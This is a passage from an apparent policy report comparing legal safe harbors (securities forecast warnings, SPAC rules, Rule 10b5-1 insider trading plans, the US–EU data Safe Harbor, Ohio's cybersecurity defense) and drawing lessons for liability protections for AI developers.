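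When risk warnings were voluntary, the safe harbor produced good ones mainly from companies that expected to need it. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) examined the lists of risks that companies published to support their forecasts. Companies at greater risk of being sued by investors named more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. From late 2005, the SEC required most companies to include risk factors in their annual reports, whether or not they wanted the safe harbor. The gap then narrowed because low-risk companies improved their warnings.

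Many forecasts, such as "we expect strong demand," contain no numbers. Cazier, Merkley and Treu studied statements of this kind in *When Are Firms Sued for Qualitative Disclosures?* (2020) and found that optimistic language about the present or past was more closely associated with lawsuits than optimistic language about the future. This fits the Act's design, though it also gives companies a reason to recast doubtful claims about the present as optimistic forecasts.

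Courts and regulators may encourage boilerplate. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to criticize risk sections that were longer and more standardized. Lawyers therefore have reason to add pages of familiar risks, even if nobody reads them. Investors seem to want specifics instead. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), by Hope, Hu and Lu, reported stronger market reactions to annual reports whose risk sections included more specific details, such as names, places and amounts.

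The SEC tried to shorten risk factor sections in 2020 by requiring a summary whenever they exceeded fifteen pages. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins Highlights State Competition and Disclosure Reform* (2026) reports that many companies kept the long version and added the summary, so readers received more text.

### Removing SPACs in 2024

A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, is a shell company that raises money from the public to merge with a private business it has not yet chosen. The merger gives that business a stock market listing without an IPO of its own. A business preparing an IPO usually avoids publishing forecasts, because the safe harbor does not cover forecasts made in an IPO. A business merging with a SPAC often published forecasts covering several years, and its lawyers could argue that the 1995 Act's safe harbor applied because the deal was a merger.

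A SPAC's sponsors, the people who set it up, have a strong reason to want attractive forecasts. Suppose a SPAC sells 20 million shares at $10 each, and its sponsors get another 5 million for almost nothing. If there is no merger, investors get their money back and the sponsors' shares are worthless. If there is a merger and the shares fall to $4, the sponsors still hold $20 million of stock, while investors who kept their shares have lost 60% of their money. Investors can also ask for their money back at the time of the merger, so the sponsors benefit from anything that persuades investors to keep their shares.

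In early 2021, while preparing to merge with a SPAC, the electric car maker Lucid forecast 20,000 deliveries and $2.2 billion of revenue for 2022. It delivered 4,369 cars that year and took in about $608 million. Parts shortages contributed, so the miss does not prove that anyone lied.

Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues found in *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (2022) that only about 35% of the companies they studied met or beat their revenue projections. *Should SPAC Forecasts Be Sacked?*, by Dambra, Even-Tov and George, linked aggressive growth forecasts to more buying by small investors and worse returns later. These results are good reason to be suspicious of SPAC forecasts, but they do not show how much of the optimism came from the safe harbor. Sponsors would have wanted high forecasts anyway, and boards also used them to justify the price of a merger.

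Congress had tried to keep shell companies out of the safe harbor in 1995 by excluding offerings by any "blank check company," but it left the SEC to define the term. The SEC's existing definition, aimed at an older kind of fraud, covered only shells that issued penny stock, a category of very cheap and risky shares. Modern SPACs raised too much money to fall within it, so they could claim a protection that Congress had meant to deny to companies much like them.

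In January 2024 the SEC removed the penny stock requirement from its definition of a blank check company, so from July 1, 2024, SPACs could no longer use the statutory safe harbor for forecasts about their mergers. The SEC also required SPACs to explain the basis and main assumptions of their projections, and it made the private business share legal responsibility for the merger's registration document. Because the SEC controlled the definition, it could end the protection for one group without asking Congress to reopen the Act for everyone else. It had proposed the change in March 2022, so companies had more than two years to prepare.

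SPACs also kept some protection after the withdrawal. Courts have their own doctrine, "bespeaks caution," under which a specific warning can defeat a claim over a forecast that the Act does not cover. Investors must still prove fraud or another violation. A SPAC with a careful warning therefore lost certainty and an easier defense, but it did not become liable for every missed target.

There seems to be no published comparison of SPAC forecasts before and after July 2024. A simple count of deals would be misleading because the number of new SPACs had already fallen from 613 in 2021 to 31 in 2023, according to data kept by the finance professor Jay Ritter, as interest rates rose and earlier deals did badly. The number rose to 57 in 2024. A useful study would measure how many merging businesses still publish forecasts, how many years the forecasts cover and how often the businesses miss them.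 Businesses that merged under the new rule have not yet reached most of the years they forecast.

### Proposals from the SEC in 2026

Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in 2025, wants shorter risk sections. In February 2026 he complained that companies had to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency" to protect themselves from lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). He suggested a shared list of general dangers, such as natural disasters, that companies could refer to. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes his other idea, a new safe harbor for companies that say nothing about the effects of widely publicized events likely to affect most companies.

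The second idea could remove a lot of useless text, since investors do not need every company to tell them about a war already in the news. But an event that affects most companies slightly may ruin one of them, such as a manufacturer whose only factory is near the fighting. The safe harbor would work best if it covered the event itself and left companies responsible for disclosing any unusual exposure to it.

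Atkins also wants more companies to go public. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets Through Regulatory Simplification*, he called SPACs a "popular workaround" and cited 514 SPAC mergers between 2021 and 2025. He said he wanted to make ordinary IPOs easier, including by simplifying the rules on what companies may say beforehand. The 1995 Act lets the SEC change the Act's exclusions by rule, so the SEC could extend the forecast safe harbor to IPOs or restore it for SPACs, but Atkins proposed neither in those remarks.

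The SEC has been friendlier to businesses that have already completed a SPAC merger. In May 2026 it proposed letting them, but not shell companies, use a faster way to register new shares. Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg (2026), in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, expected people to question whether former SPACs pose more risk than companies that held an IPO, because former SPACs often have shorter histories.

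Two other changes could weaken the incentive to write good warnings. In September 2025 the SEC said companies may require shareholders to take securities claims to private arbitration. A company that did so would have less reason to care whether a judge found its warnings meaningful. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one semiannual report in place of three quarterly ones, which would give them fewer regular occasions to revise outdated warnings.

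### What a published warning should have to contain

Some AI bills would protect developers that publish safety reports. If the condition for protection is loosely worded, a developer could satisfy it much as American Express tried to. Suppose a developer writes in 2026 that its models "could help someone make a biological weapon" and that "safeguards may fail." In 2027 its testers find an easy way around the safeguards, but the developer publishes the same two warnings. Both are true and concern a serious danger, but readers learn nothing about what the testers found. A regulator who checked only that the report mentioned biological weapons and safeguards would approve it.

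The condition should require the developer to state what has changed since its last report, including any test result that altered its view of the danger, or to state that nothing has changed. Either statement would be a claim about the present, which the developer's test records could prove false much more easily than a warning that safeguards "may fail". Requiring wording specific to the company would not be enough, because Baxter's warning named its own products. Requiring new wording each year would not be enough either, since a developer could have a model rewrite the old text in seconds.

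Numbers would help where they exist. "Testers got past the safeguard in 12 of 100 attempts, compared with 3 last year" is far more informative than another paragraph about possible misuse. Easterbrook's worry about helping competitors applies here too, so the developer could disclose the testers' method only to the regulator, much as an outside researcher could withhold a dangerous prompt. The developer should also rank the main dangers. Otherwise, its lawyers would have good reason to hide an alarming result in a list of eighty dangers.

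Lawmakers should also avoid the "or" in the 1995 Act, which protects a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. A developer should keep its protection only if its report is adequate and no executive who approved the report knew that it was misleading. This would make some lawsuits longer, since plaintiffs would ask for evidence of what executives knew. A regulator could reduce the delay by comparing each report with the developer's test records when the report comes out. A judge would then have an independent account of what the developer knew before deciding whether to give plaintiffs access to its emails.

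## Prearranged trading plans for company insiders

The 1995 Act protects executives who make forecasts about their companies. Rule 10b5-1, another securities rule, protects them when they sell their companies' shares. The SEC adopted it in 2000 and tightened it in 2022, after researchers found signs that some executives were exploiting it. Because insiders have to report their trades, researchers could also measure much of what happened after the 2022 change.

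### From adopting a plan to selling the shares

Executives often receive much of their pay in shares and have ordinary reasons to sell some, such as buying a house or spreading their risk. But they may not trade while aware of inside information (important facts the public doesn't know). Under Rule 10b5-1, an executive who has no inside information can give a broker a written plan for future sales. If the executive later learns something important and the broker sells as planned, the executive has an affirmative defense because they decided on the sale before learning it.

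Suppose a chief executive adopts a plan on March 1 to sell 10,000 shares at the start of each month from June. In late July the executive hears that the company's biggest customer is leaving. A few days later the broker sells 10,000 shares at $50. The company announces the customer's departure on August 10, and the price drops to $35. The executive has avoided a $150,000 loss without breaking the law, because the March plan had already fixed the sale.

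The original rule left executives a lot of discretion. They could adopt a plan just before bad news and have the broker sell the next day, and outsiders could hardly tell what the executives had known. A plan could be a single sale, little different from an ordinary order to a broker. Executives could also run several plans at once and cancel any that turned out to be badly timed.

SEC guidance allowed insiders to cancel their trading plans even when they had inside information. Suppose a drug company's shares trade at $50, and trial results are equally likely to move them to $70 or $30. An executive adopts a plan in good faith to sell 10,000 shares the week before the results. If the executive learns the outcome early, cancels the sale when the news is good and lets it go ahead when the news is bad, each share ends up worth $70 or sells for $50, an average of $60. That is $10 a share more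 than if the sale always went ahead, or $100,000 in total. Even so, the rule allowing these plans isn't necessarily harmful overall. In the theoretical model in Lenkey's *Cancellable Insider Trading Plans* (2019), the rule generally benefits both insiders and other investors, as long as insiders have a large enough information advantage.

### Signs of gaming in share prices

Researchers can't see what an executive knew, so they look at how the share price moved after the sale. If a company's shares fall 6% while its industry falls 2%, the abnormal return is −4%. One fall may be luck, but over thousands of sales, abnormal returns should average about zero if the sellers had no special knowledge.

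*SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (Jagolinzer, 2009) found that insiders with prearranged trading plans tended to sell after their companies had done well and before the companies did badly, and that they gained more from their timing than colleagues without plans. Share prices also tended to rise after insiders ended their plans early, as one would expect if they canceled sales when they knew good news was coming. The finding about cancellations relied on companies that chose to disclose them, so it may not hold for others.

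A larger study could compare plans by their features. Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming the System*, examined 20,595 plans that 10,123 executives used to sell $105.3 billion of shares between January 2016 and May 2020. They identified three warning signs:

- **A short wait.** About 14% of plans began selling within 30 days of adoption, and 1% on the same day. Over the six months after the first sale, shares in the under-30-day group did 2.5% worse than their industry. The figure was 1.5% for waits of 30 to 60 days, and the effect disappeared after that.
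- **A single sale.** Almost half of the plans covered only one trade. Single-trade plans avoided losses however long the executive waited, and those with short waits avoided an average fall of 4%.
- **A sale before the next results.** In 38% of plans, the executive adopted the plan and began selling before the company announced that quarter's earnings. The shares then did 2% to 3% worse than their industry.

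Prices can fall after a sale for other reasons. Investors may see that the chief executive is selling and sell too. Executives may also be good at noticing when the market has overvalued their company, and they can legally sell on that judgment if they use only public information. Investors' reactions probably don't explain why shares did worst when insiders sold soonest after adopting a plan, because investors often couldn't see when a plan had been adopted. However, the quickest sales were about 50% larger than those made after more than six months, and large sales may alarm investors more. Larcker and his co-authors acknowledged that they could not show any particular trade was improper.

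Other researchers found less abuse. Sen (2008) reported that returns after plan sales were indistinguishable from zero. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) studied 13,930 share sales by chief executives, 8,554 of them under plans. According to the McCombs School of Business' *SEC Insider Trading Rule Has Loopholes*, abnormal profits were smaller inside plans than outside them, except when a chief executive sold a large part of their holding. These results suggest that many executives used plans honestly while a minority exploited them, which was a reason for the SEC to keep the rule but change its conditions.

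The SEC was better placed to judge this than the antitrust agencies, whose safety zone left no record of its users, but the SEC's records were hard to use. Insiders had to report every trade within two business days but did not have to say whether it was part of a plan. A separate notice, for sales of restricted stock, did give the date of the plan. But from 2016 to 2019, insiders filed 99% of these notices by mail, and the SEC kept the paper copies in a reading room and destroyed them after 90 days. Larcker and colleagues had to buy their data from a company that scanned the forms.

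### The 2022 conditions

The SEC adopted the new conditions in December 2022, and most took effect in early 2023. It had proposed a wait of 120 days for directors and officers but settled on a minimum of 90. The American Bar Association had warned that if the wait was long, people with honest reasons to sell, such as an unexpected need for cash, would do so outside plans. The SEC also dropped a proposed wait for companies buying back their own shares, a change the law firm Davis Polk welcomed.

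| Abuse | Condition since 2023 | What an insider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Selling soon after adopting a plan | Directors and officers wait 90 days, or until two business days after the financial report for that quarter if that is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other employees wait 30 days. | Sell ahead of bad news that takes longer to emerge |
| Adopting a plan with inside information | Directors and officers certify in writing that they have none. | Lie, at greater legal risk |
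| Manipulating a plan later, for example by delaying company news | The insider must act in good faith for the whole life of the plan, not only when adopting it. | Exploit doubt about what good faith requires |
| Running several plans and canceling some | Plans may not overlap, with a few exceptions, such as sales to pay tax on stock awards. | Cancel the only plan |
| Presenting one large sale as a plan | Only one single-trade plan qualifies in any 12 months. | Make one such sale a year |
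| Hiding the use of plans | Companies disclose each quarter which plans directors and officers adopted or ended. Insiders mark plan trades on their trade reports. | Cancel a plan months before the public finds out |
| Backdating gifts of shares | Insiders report gifts within two business days, not up to 45 days after the company's financial year. | Backdate by a day or two |

The waiting period is the most useful of these because a regulator can check it by comparing dates. By the time an executive can sell, the company has usually published the results the executive might have known about. The certification adds much less, since the old rule already denied protection to anyone who had inside information when adopting a plan. Certifying mainly makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance of that condition.

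The SEC grandfathered plans that insiders had adopted before February 27, 2023, so sales under them could continue on the old terms.

### The Peizer case

Terren Peizer, the chief executive of the health care company Ontrak, adopted two trading plans in 2021, before any waiting period applied. He adopted the first in May, shortly after learning that Ontrak's largest customer had serious doubts about its contract. He adopted the second in August, about an hour after Ontrak's chief negotiator told him the contract would probably end. According to the Justice Department's *Former CEO and Chairman of Florida-Based Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced*, two brokers, a senior colleague and lawyers had warned him to wait, but he began selling on the next trading day after adopting each plan. Six days after he adopted the second plan, Ontrak announced that the customer had left, and its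 shares fell by more than 44%. Peizer avoided about $12.5 million in losses.

In June 2024 a jury convicted Ontrak's founder in the first insider trading prosecution based entirely on prearranged trading plans. According to the law firm Troutman (2025), his lawyers had argued that he told Ontrak about the plans and that its compliance officer approved them. Telling the company and getting approval was no defense if he had concealed or ignored what he knew about an Ontrak customer. *Ontrak Founder Can't Wipe Novel Insider Trading Verdict* (Scharf, 2024) reported that the judge upheld the verdict in October 2024, finding "more than enough evidence" for it. In June 2025 she sentenced him to 42 months in prison, fined him about $5.2 million and ordered him to forfeit $12.7 million.

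President Trump fully pardoned Peizer on January 16, 2026, but the pardon did not cover fines or restitution he had already paid. In March the judge dismissed the judgment and vacated the forfeiture order, according to Peizer's lawyers at King & Spalding (2026). Willkie's *SEC dismisses insider trading case against former healthcare CEO* (2026) reports that the SEC agreed on August 7 to drop its civil case for good. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position in other cases.

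The verdict suggests that the old rule could be used to convict a flagrant abuser, but only after prosecutors had reconstructed what he knew and when. The new waiting period makes that reconstruction unnecessary in many cases. Dunshee (2026), in *Rule 10b5-1 Plans*, thought it made the same facts unlikely to recur. That is clearly right about the August plan, since Peizer could not have sold before November. But 90 days from early May is early August, so the first plan might still have allowed some sales just before the announcement, depending on when Ontrak published its quarterly report. The waiting period works best against trading on news that the company must soon disclose, and is less effective when the inside information is about a relationship that deteriorates over a whole summer.

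### What insiders did after 2023

Insiders largely obeyed the waiting period. In *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025) examined 174,634 share sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024. Among plan sales with a known adoption date, the proportion made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. Some of the remaining early sales were under grandfathered plans, but several hundred under newer plans broke the rule and so had no protection. Many sales shifted to 90 to 120 days after adoption, just past the minimum, much as Morse's account of safe harbors would predict.

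Few insiders stopped using plans. Plans covered 52.5% of sales before the change and 50.3% afterwards. The actual drop was probably somewhat larger, because insiders did not have to identify plan sales before 2023. Plan use fell by 8.6 percentage points more among insiders who had previously sold within 90 days of adopting a plan than among other insiders.

These insiders made far fewer sales under plans but about as many outside them as before, so they do not seem to have simply moved their sales elsewhere. Their sales outside plans remained suspicious, however. After 2023, other insiders' unplanned sales became less likely to precede a fall in the share price, but theirs did not. A stricter safe harbor can stop people from using it as cover, but it does little about their conduct outside it.

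It is less certain that executives now profit less from inside information. Kim and colleagues found that abnormal returns after plan sales rose by 1.9 percentage points over 30 days and 6.3 points over 180 days, so insiders avoided less in losses by selling. Insiders also became less likely to sell under a plan before disappointing earnings. To check whether investors had merely become less alarmed by plan sales, the researchers measured price movements on the day of the trade, before the public knew who was selling, and found that these had shrunk too.

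In *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025) analyzed 158,000 sales by executives and reached a different conclusion. They agreed that quick sales and single-trade plans had been unusually profitable and that the new conditions had closed these loopholes. But they found that executives' abnormal returns did not decline overall. They suggested that some executives may have restrained themselves before the change, and that others may have shifted to trades that the new rule only just allows.

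The choice of years may explain part of the disagreement. Kim and his co-authors compared a period that included the falling market of 2022 with one in which prices mostly rose. Their main results on returns held when they left out 2022, but were weaker when they extended the earlier period back to 2006. Prosecutors also charged Peizer in March 2023, just as the new conditions took effect, and the charges may have frightened other executives.

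Companies were also changing their own rules. In *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, Honigsberg and Jackson (2026) pointed out that law firms had been telling clients to strengthen their trading policies since 2020, and that one had recommended a waiting period before the SEC required it. The improvement was concentrated in companies where quick sales had been common, but this doesn't settle the cause, because those companies were the most affected by the new conditions and also had the most room to tighten their own policies. The evidence that the SEC changed when executives sell is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduced their profits.

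The change may also have had a drawback. Insiders' sales can help prices reflect what the insiders know, and Kim and his co-authors found that prices became somewhat less efficient at the companies that the new conditions affected most.

Cancellation remains the biggest gap. The researchers found 311 cases between June 2023 and June 2025 in which insiders appeared to have ended a selling plan by choice, and share prices tended to rise afterwards. Companies disclosed these cancellations an average of 82 days later, too late to be of much use to investors. No comprehensive figures exist from before 2023, so nobody can tell whether the disclosure requirement reduced cancellations.

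Faster reporting seems to have worked better for gifts. An American who gives shares to charity can often deduct what they were worth on the day of the gift, so an insider has a reason to backdate the gift to a day when the price was high. Before insiders had to report gifts promptly, the share price tended to peak on the reported date of gifts worth more than $1 million and then fall. Afterward, that pattern disappeared, and the average reporting delay fell from 55 days to five. The total value of gifts did not drop. The study did not establish whether some insiders gave shares away to avoid the new conditions on plans.

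### Choosing and canceling AI evaluations

An AI developer would have similar discretion if a law protected companies that commission outside evaluations. It could arrange five evaluations, cancel three that were going badly and claim protection based on the other two. Or it could commission an evaluation after its own staff had found a serious fault, so that it appeared to have discovered the fault through responsible testing.

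The developer should register each evaluation with the regulator before it begins, and a senior executive should certify which relevant faults the company already knows about. The safe harbor should not cover any fault the executive knowingly leaves out. If the developer cancels an evaluation, it should tell the regulator within two business days, give the reason and hand over the results so far. A quarterly summary would be too slow, since the developer might release the model before the regulator learned of the cancellation.

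A 90-day waiting period would be a mistake in AI safety regulation. Inside information loses its value to a seller as the public learns it, but a fault in a model can keep hurting people until someone repairs it. The regulator should also collect the registrations electronically and keep them, so that researchers can compare the evaluations developers finished with the ones they abandoned.

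## The US–EU data transfer Safe Harbor

The US–EU Safe Harbor, which governed transfers of personal data from 2000 to 2015, relied mostly on written certification, unlike the SEC's rules for trading plans, where certification plays only a small part. American companies declared each year that they followed a set of privacy principles, and officials seldom checked. The EU's highest court ended the arrangement with immediate effect, for a reason that had little to do with whether the declarations were true.

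### Joining by declaration

Since 1995, European law has generally forbidden companies to send personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can lift the ban for a country by finding its protection adequate. The United States had no general privacy law, so in July 2000 the Commission accepted a compromise that let Europeans' data go to any American company that signed up to seven principles issued by the US Commerce Department. A French retailer could send its staff records to an American payroll company on the department's list of participants without negotiating special contract terms.

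To join, a company published a privacy policy promising to follow the principles and told the Commerce Department that it complied. It had to renew this declaration every year. Among other things, the principles required companies to tell people why they collected their data and to give them access to an independent body that would hear complaints. If a company broke its promise, the FTC could treat this as a deceptive business practice. Banks and telephone companies could not join because they were outside the FTC's authority.

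The protection was strong because national data protection authorities had to accept the European Commission's finding until the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned it, and could suspend transfers to a particular company only in narrow circumstances. In *On the Functioning of the Safe Harbour* (2013), the Commission said it knew of no such suspension.

### What the public list contained

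Chris Connolly of the Australian consultancy Galexia downloaded the Commerce Department's list on October 17, 2008, and compared the entries with the companies' websites. *The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly 2008) reports how many entries were left after each of a series of checks.

| Check | Entries left |
|---|---|
| On the list | 1,597 |
| A separate organization that collects European data | 1,571 |
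| Certification is current | 1,109 |
| Website has a working privacy policy that mentions Safe Harbor | 925 |
| Policy names a body that hears complaints | 646 |
| That body is affordable, and claimed memberships of privacy programs are genuine | 505 |
| Anyone can read the policy without a password or a request | 354 |
| No misleading seals or claims of official certification | 348 |

Some companies had named an arbitration service that charged up to $1,200 an hour with a four-hour minimum, which few people would pay to pursue a minor privacy complaint. One company's entire policy was that it "maintains privacy measures that exceed Safe Harbor requirements." Companies with no public policy were a particular problem because the FTC might have no promise to enforce.

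Connolly tested only the principle on complaints and relied on documents, so a company's result doesn't show how well it protected data in practice. The check on public access may also have been too strict for companies that covered only their employees' data and kept the policy on an internal site. But even without that check, fewer than half of the 1,109 current members would have passed.

Another 206 organizations falsely claimed to be members, and more than half of these claims had been false for over a year. By 2013 Galexia counted 427 false claims, while current membership had risen to 3,246. If every member advertised its membership, the false share of all claims fell from about 16% to about 12%. False claims had therefore grown more slowly than membership, though a European customer still had a fair chance of encountering one.

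The Commission's 2013 review found some improvement at the Commerce Department. In 2010 the department asked 18% of first-time applicants to correct their policies or applications, and by 2013 it was asking 56%. But the department did not fully evaluate what companies did with data. It had removed 323 companies from the list by the end of 2011, mostly because they had closed, merged or asked to leave. None of the removals seems to have resulted from a compliance problem that the department itself had found.

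The FTC had promised to give priority to complaints from European authorities, but for ten years it received none. It began looking for violations itself and brought seven cases in 2009, two in 2011 (against Google and Facebook) and one in 2012 (against Myspace). In January 2014, two months after the Commission's review, it announced settlements with 12 more companies, including three National Football League teams. It announced settlements with another 13 companies in August 2015.

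Most of the early cases involved companies that had let their certification lapse but kept claiming it. Foley's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified* noted that six of them could have avoided trouble by renewing or by editing their websites. Such cases are easy to prove because the FTC only has to compare a website with the list. Discovering that a currently certified company is misusing data takes far more work. But the FTC could be tough once it had a case. Its settlements with the largest companies required privacy audits for 20 years, and in 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over claims that it had violated its FTC order.

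Private certifiers did not solve the problem. Galexia found that third parties had accredited 36 of the 206 false claimants in 2008 as Safe Harbor members. In 2014 the certifier TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 after the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 annual reviews of companies that displayed its seals. Some AI bills would replace self-certification with licensed assessors, who would also need supervision.

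### The Schrems judgment

In June 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance, an Austrian Facebook user named Max Schrems complained to the Irish data protection commissioner. He wanted the commissioner to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The commissioner refused to investigate, partly because the European Commission had already found Safe Harbor adequate. Schrems sued, and an Irish court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

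On October 6, 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2015) declared the Commission's decision invalid. The privacy principles bound only the companies that had signed up, and US national security law overrode the principles. The Commission had not found that US law limited government access to Europeans' data or gave them an effective way to challenge it. The Court also ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers by restricting national authorities' investigations.

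The judges accepted that a country may rely on self-certification, provided that officials can detect and punish violations in practice. They said they did not need to examine the content of the principles, so they would have struck down Safe Harbor even if every company had kept its promises. The Commission could have suspended the arrangement at any time, but it let the arrangement continue for years after learning of widespread violations.

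When the Commission published its 2013 review, the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, replied that the review revealed no significant deficiencies and that the main concern was national security access (Jerome 2013, in *European Commission's Safe Harbor Report Released*). The think tank was too lenient toward the companies, but it was right that national security access was the threat to Safe Harbor.

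### What companies did next

The judgment included no transition period for the about 4,500 companies affected (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Ten days later the Article 29 Working Party (2015), which represented Europe's data protection authorities, announced that any transfer still relying on Safe Harbor was unlawful. It said the authorities might take coordinated action if the EU and the United States had not found a solution by the end of January 2016. Transfers under Safe Harbor remained unlawful in the meantime, and any authority could act on a complaint before the deadline, although many people called this a grace period.

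The easiest alternative was to use standard contractual clauses, Commission-approved terms in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Large corporate groups could also ask regulators to approve binding internal rules, though this took longer.

TRUSTe's *Majority Of Companies Still Holding Out For Safe Harbor 2.0* reported on a December 2015 survey of 248 companies that had used Safe Harbor. It found that 78% were continuing with Safe Harbor while they prepared for a replacement, and about half of these were also using or preparing standard contracts. "Continuing" is ambiguous, since a company could keep following the principles without relying on them legally. TRUSTe sold compliance services, so it had an interest in showing that companies were unprepared.

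A British survey found similarly mixed responses. According to DMA's *Find out how the invalidation of Safe Harbour affects business*, 43% of businesses had not stopped sending data to the United States, 30% were using standard contracts and 40% had no alternative in place. Only 9% had lost money by halting transfers.

By the summer of 2016, more than 80% of companies sending data from the EU to the United States relied on contracts to do so, according to *Privacy Shield faces skepticism in the marketplace* (Pfeifle, 2016). The surveys covered different groups, so they do not measure how many companies switched. But the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information inspected 35 international companies and announced in *Inadmissible data transfer to the USA* (2016) that the vast majority had moved to standard contracts, while a few still had no legal basis after six months.

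Hamburg's data protection regulator fined three companies that were slow to replace Safe Harbor: Adobe (€8,000), the drinks maker Punica (€9,000) and Unilever (€11,000), according to delegedata's *Hamburg Data Protection Watchdog Fines International Companies For Illegal Data Transfers* (2016). The maximum fine was €300,000, but the regulator reduced the fines because all three had switched to contracts once it began proceedings, and such small fines gave other companies little reason to switch quickly.

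Storing data in Europe was a more expensive response. In TRUSTe's survey, 24% of companies were considering European data centers, and 4% were looking to reduce their European investment. Albright Stonebridge Group's *Safe Harbor and the Path Forward* described Microsoft's plan to let customers keep data on servers in Germany, but Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for that service in 2018.

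Many companies carried on because they expected politicians to restore the protection, as in the 2025 lapse of the cyber threat sharing law. Politicians did replace Safe Harbor, but the replacement was not retroactive. The ruling probably caused so little disruption mainly because companies could sign a standard contract within weeks. Companies that had relied on the antitrust safety zone had no similar ready-made alternative when the agencies withdrew it.

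### Two replacements and a second legal basis

The Commission approved the first replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016. Companies were wary, and FindLaw reported that barely 100 had certified early on. In a survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), 73% of American companies under the FTC's authority had used Safe Harbor, but only 42% planned to use Privacy Shield (IAPP's *Privacy Shield Skepticism and Pending Legal Action Against Standard Contractual Clauses*). Omer Tene of the IAPP suggested that companies might see Privacy Shield as a stopgap that would not satisfy Europe's forthcoming privacy regulation (SC Magazine's *34% of privacy pros expect their companies to certify under Privacy Shield*).

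The reluctance didn't last, and more than 5,000 companies had joined Privacy Shield by July 2020. That month the Court of Justice struck it down in a second case involving Schrems, again because of American surveillance law. The Commission approved the current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, according to Wery's *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (2025).

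Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, has appealed that judgment to the Court of Justice. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the framework can't survive without an independent regulator, and asked the Commission to withdraw it in an orderly way.

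*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported in November that officials on both sides still considered the framework sound. The Commission's representative said the ruling mainly concerned commercial enforcement, not government access to data. Latombe's appeal was still pending and Schrems was preparing another challenge, yet more than 3,700 organizations were participating. Companies are evidently willing to join a scheme that a court may soon end, probably because joining is cheap.

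Many companies also keep a second legal basis for transfers. In 2017, interest in Privacy Shield rose, but the share of organizations using standard contracts also rose, from 80% to 88%, according to IAPP's *As Privacy Shield interest increases, organizations await review results*. After the 2020 judgment, DIGITALEUROPE's *Schrems 2 data transfers survey* (2020) found that 85% of almost 300 businesses used standard contracts. This is consistent with companies having learned to treat certification as temporary, but they also need contracts to send data to other countries, and none of these surveys shows how many used them before 2015. The evidence that companies have a fallback is therefore stronger than the evidence that the two judgments caused them to adopt it.

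Standard contracts are also a less secure fallback than they appear. In 2020 the Court of Justice left them valid but required companies to check that the recipient could protect the data to European standards. Neither a contract nor a certificate can stop an American intelligence agency from demanding data. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States under such contracts.

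A second legal basis for data transfers helps most when it doesn't share the first one's weakness. Suppose a company thinks its certification and its contracts each have a 20% chance of failing within five years. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 4%. If half of the rulings that would end the certification would also defeat the contracts, the chance is 10%.

### Equivalent rules for AI developers

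California's SB 53 has a safe harbor for developers that follow a federal incident-reporting rule the state has designated as equivalent. Like the US–EU arrangement, this safe harbor relies on declarations, and its protection depends on another government's law.

The Safe Harbor record is good evidence that such declarations need checking. California should publish a list of the developers that have made one, with renewal dates, and remove lapsed entries automatically. It should also compare a developer's federal reports with its internal incident records. The Commerce Department could hardly have inspected 3,246 companies a year, but California could inspect every frontier developer because there are so few.

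Surveillance law has no close counterpart in incident reporting, so the Schrems judgments offer a narrower lesson, that a safe harbor can end for reasons its users cannot control. If Congress weakened the federal rule, California would have to revoke the designation even if developers had reported honestly. The disruption would probably be smaller than in 2015, because companies transfer data every day but report serious incidents only occasionally. Developers could also prepare by keeping a process ready for reporting directly to California.

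Companies that left Safe Harbor had to keep applying its principles to any data they had received as members, for as long as they held it. An AI developer that gains protection by promising to repair a fault should likewise have to finish the repair, even if it leaves the scheme or the scheme ends.

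## Liability protection for AI developers that follow safety rules

Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that wants protection from lawsuits after a data breach must prove in court that it was following a recognized security standard. This is a stricter requirement than the declarations companies made to join the US–EU Safe Harbor. Other states have adopted versions of the Ohio law, which is the closest existing model for proposals to protect AI developers that follow safety rules.

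### Cybersecurity defenses in Ohio and other states

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a business an affirmative defense if hackers steal customers' records and the customers sue. To qualify, the business must have and follow a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the state's list, which includes guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and from private standards bodies. The program must also suit the business's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. The defense covers only tort claims, such as negligence, so customers can still sue for breach of contract.

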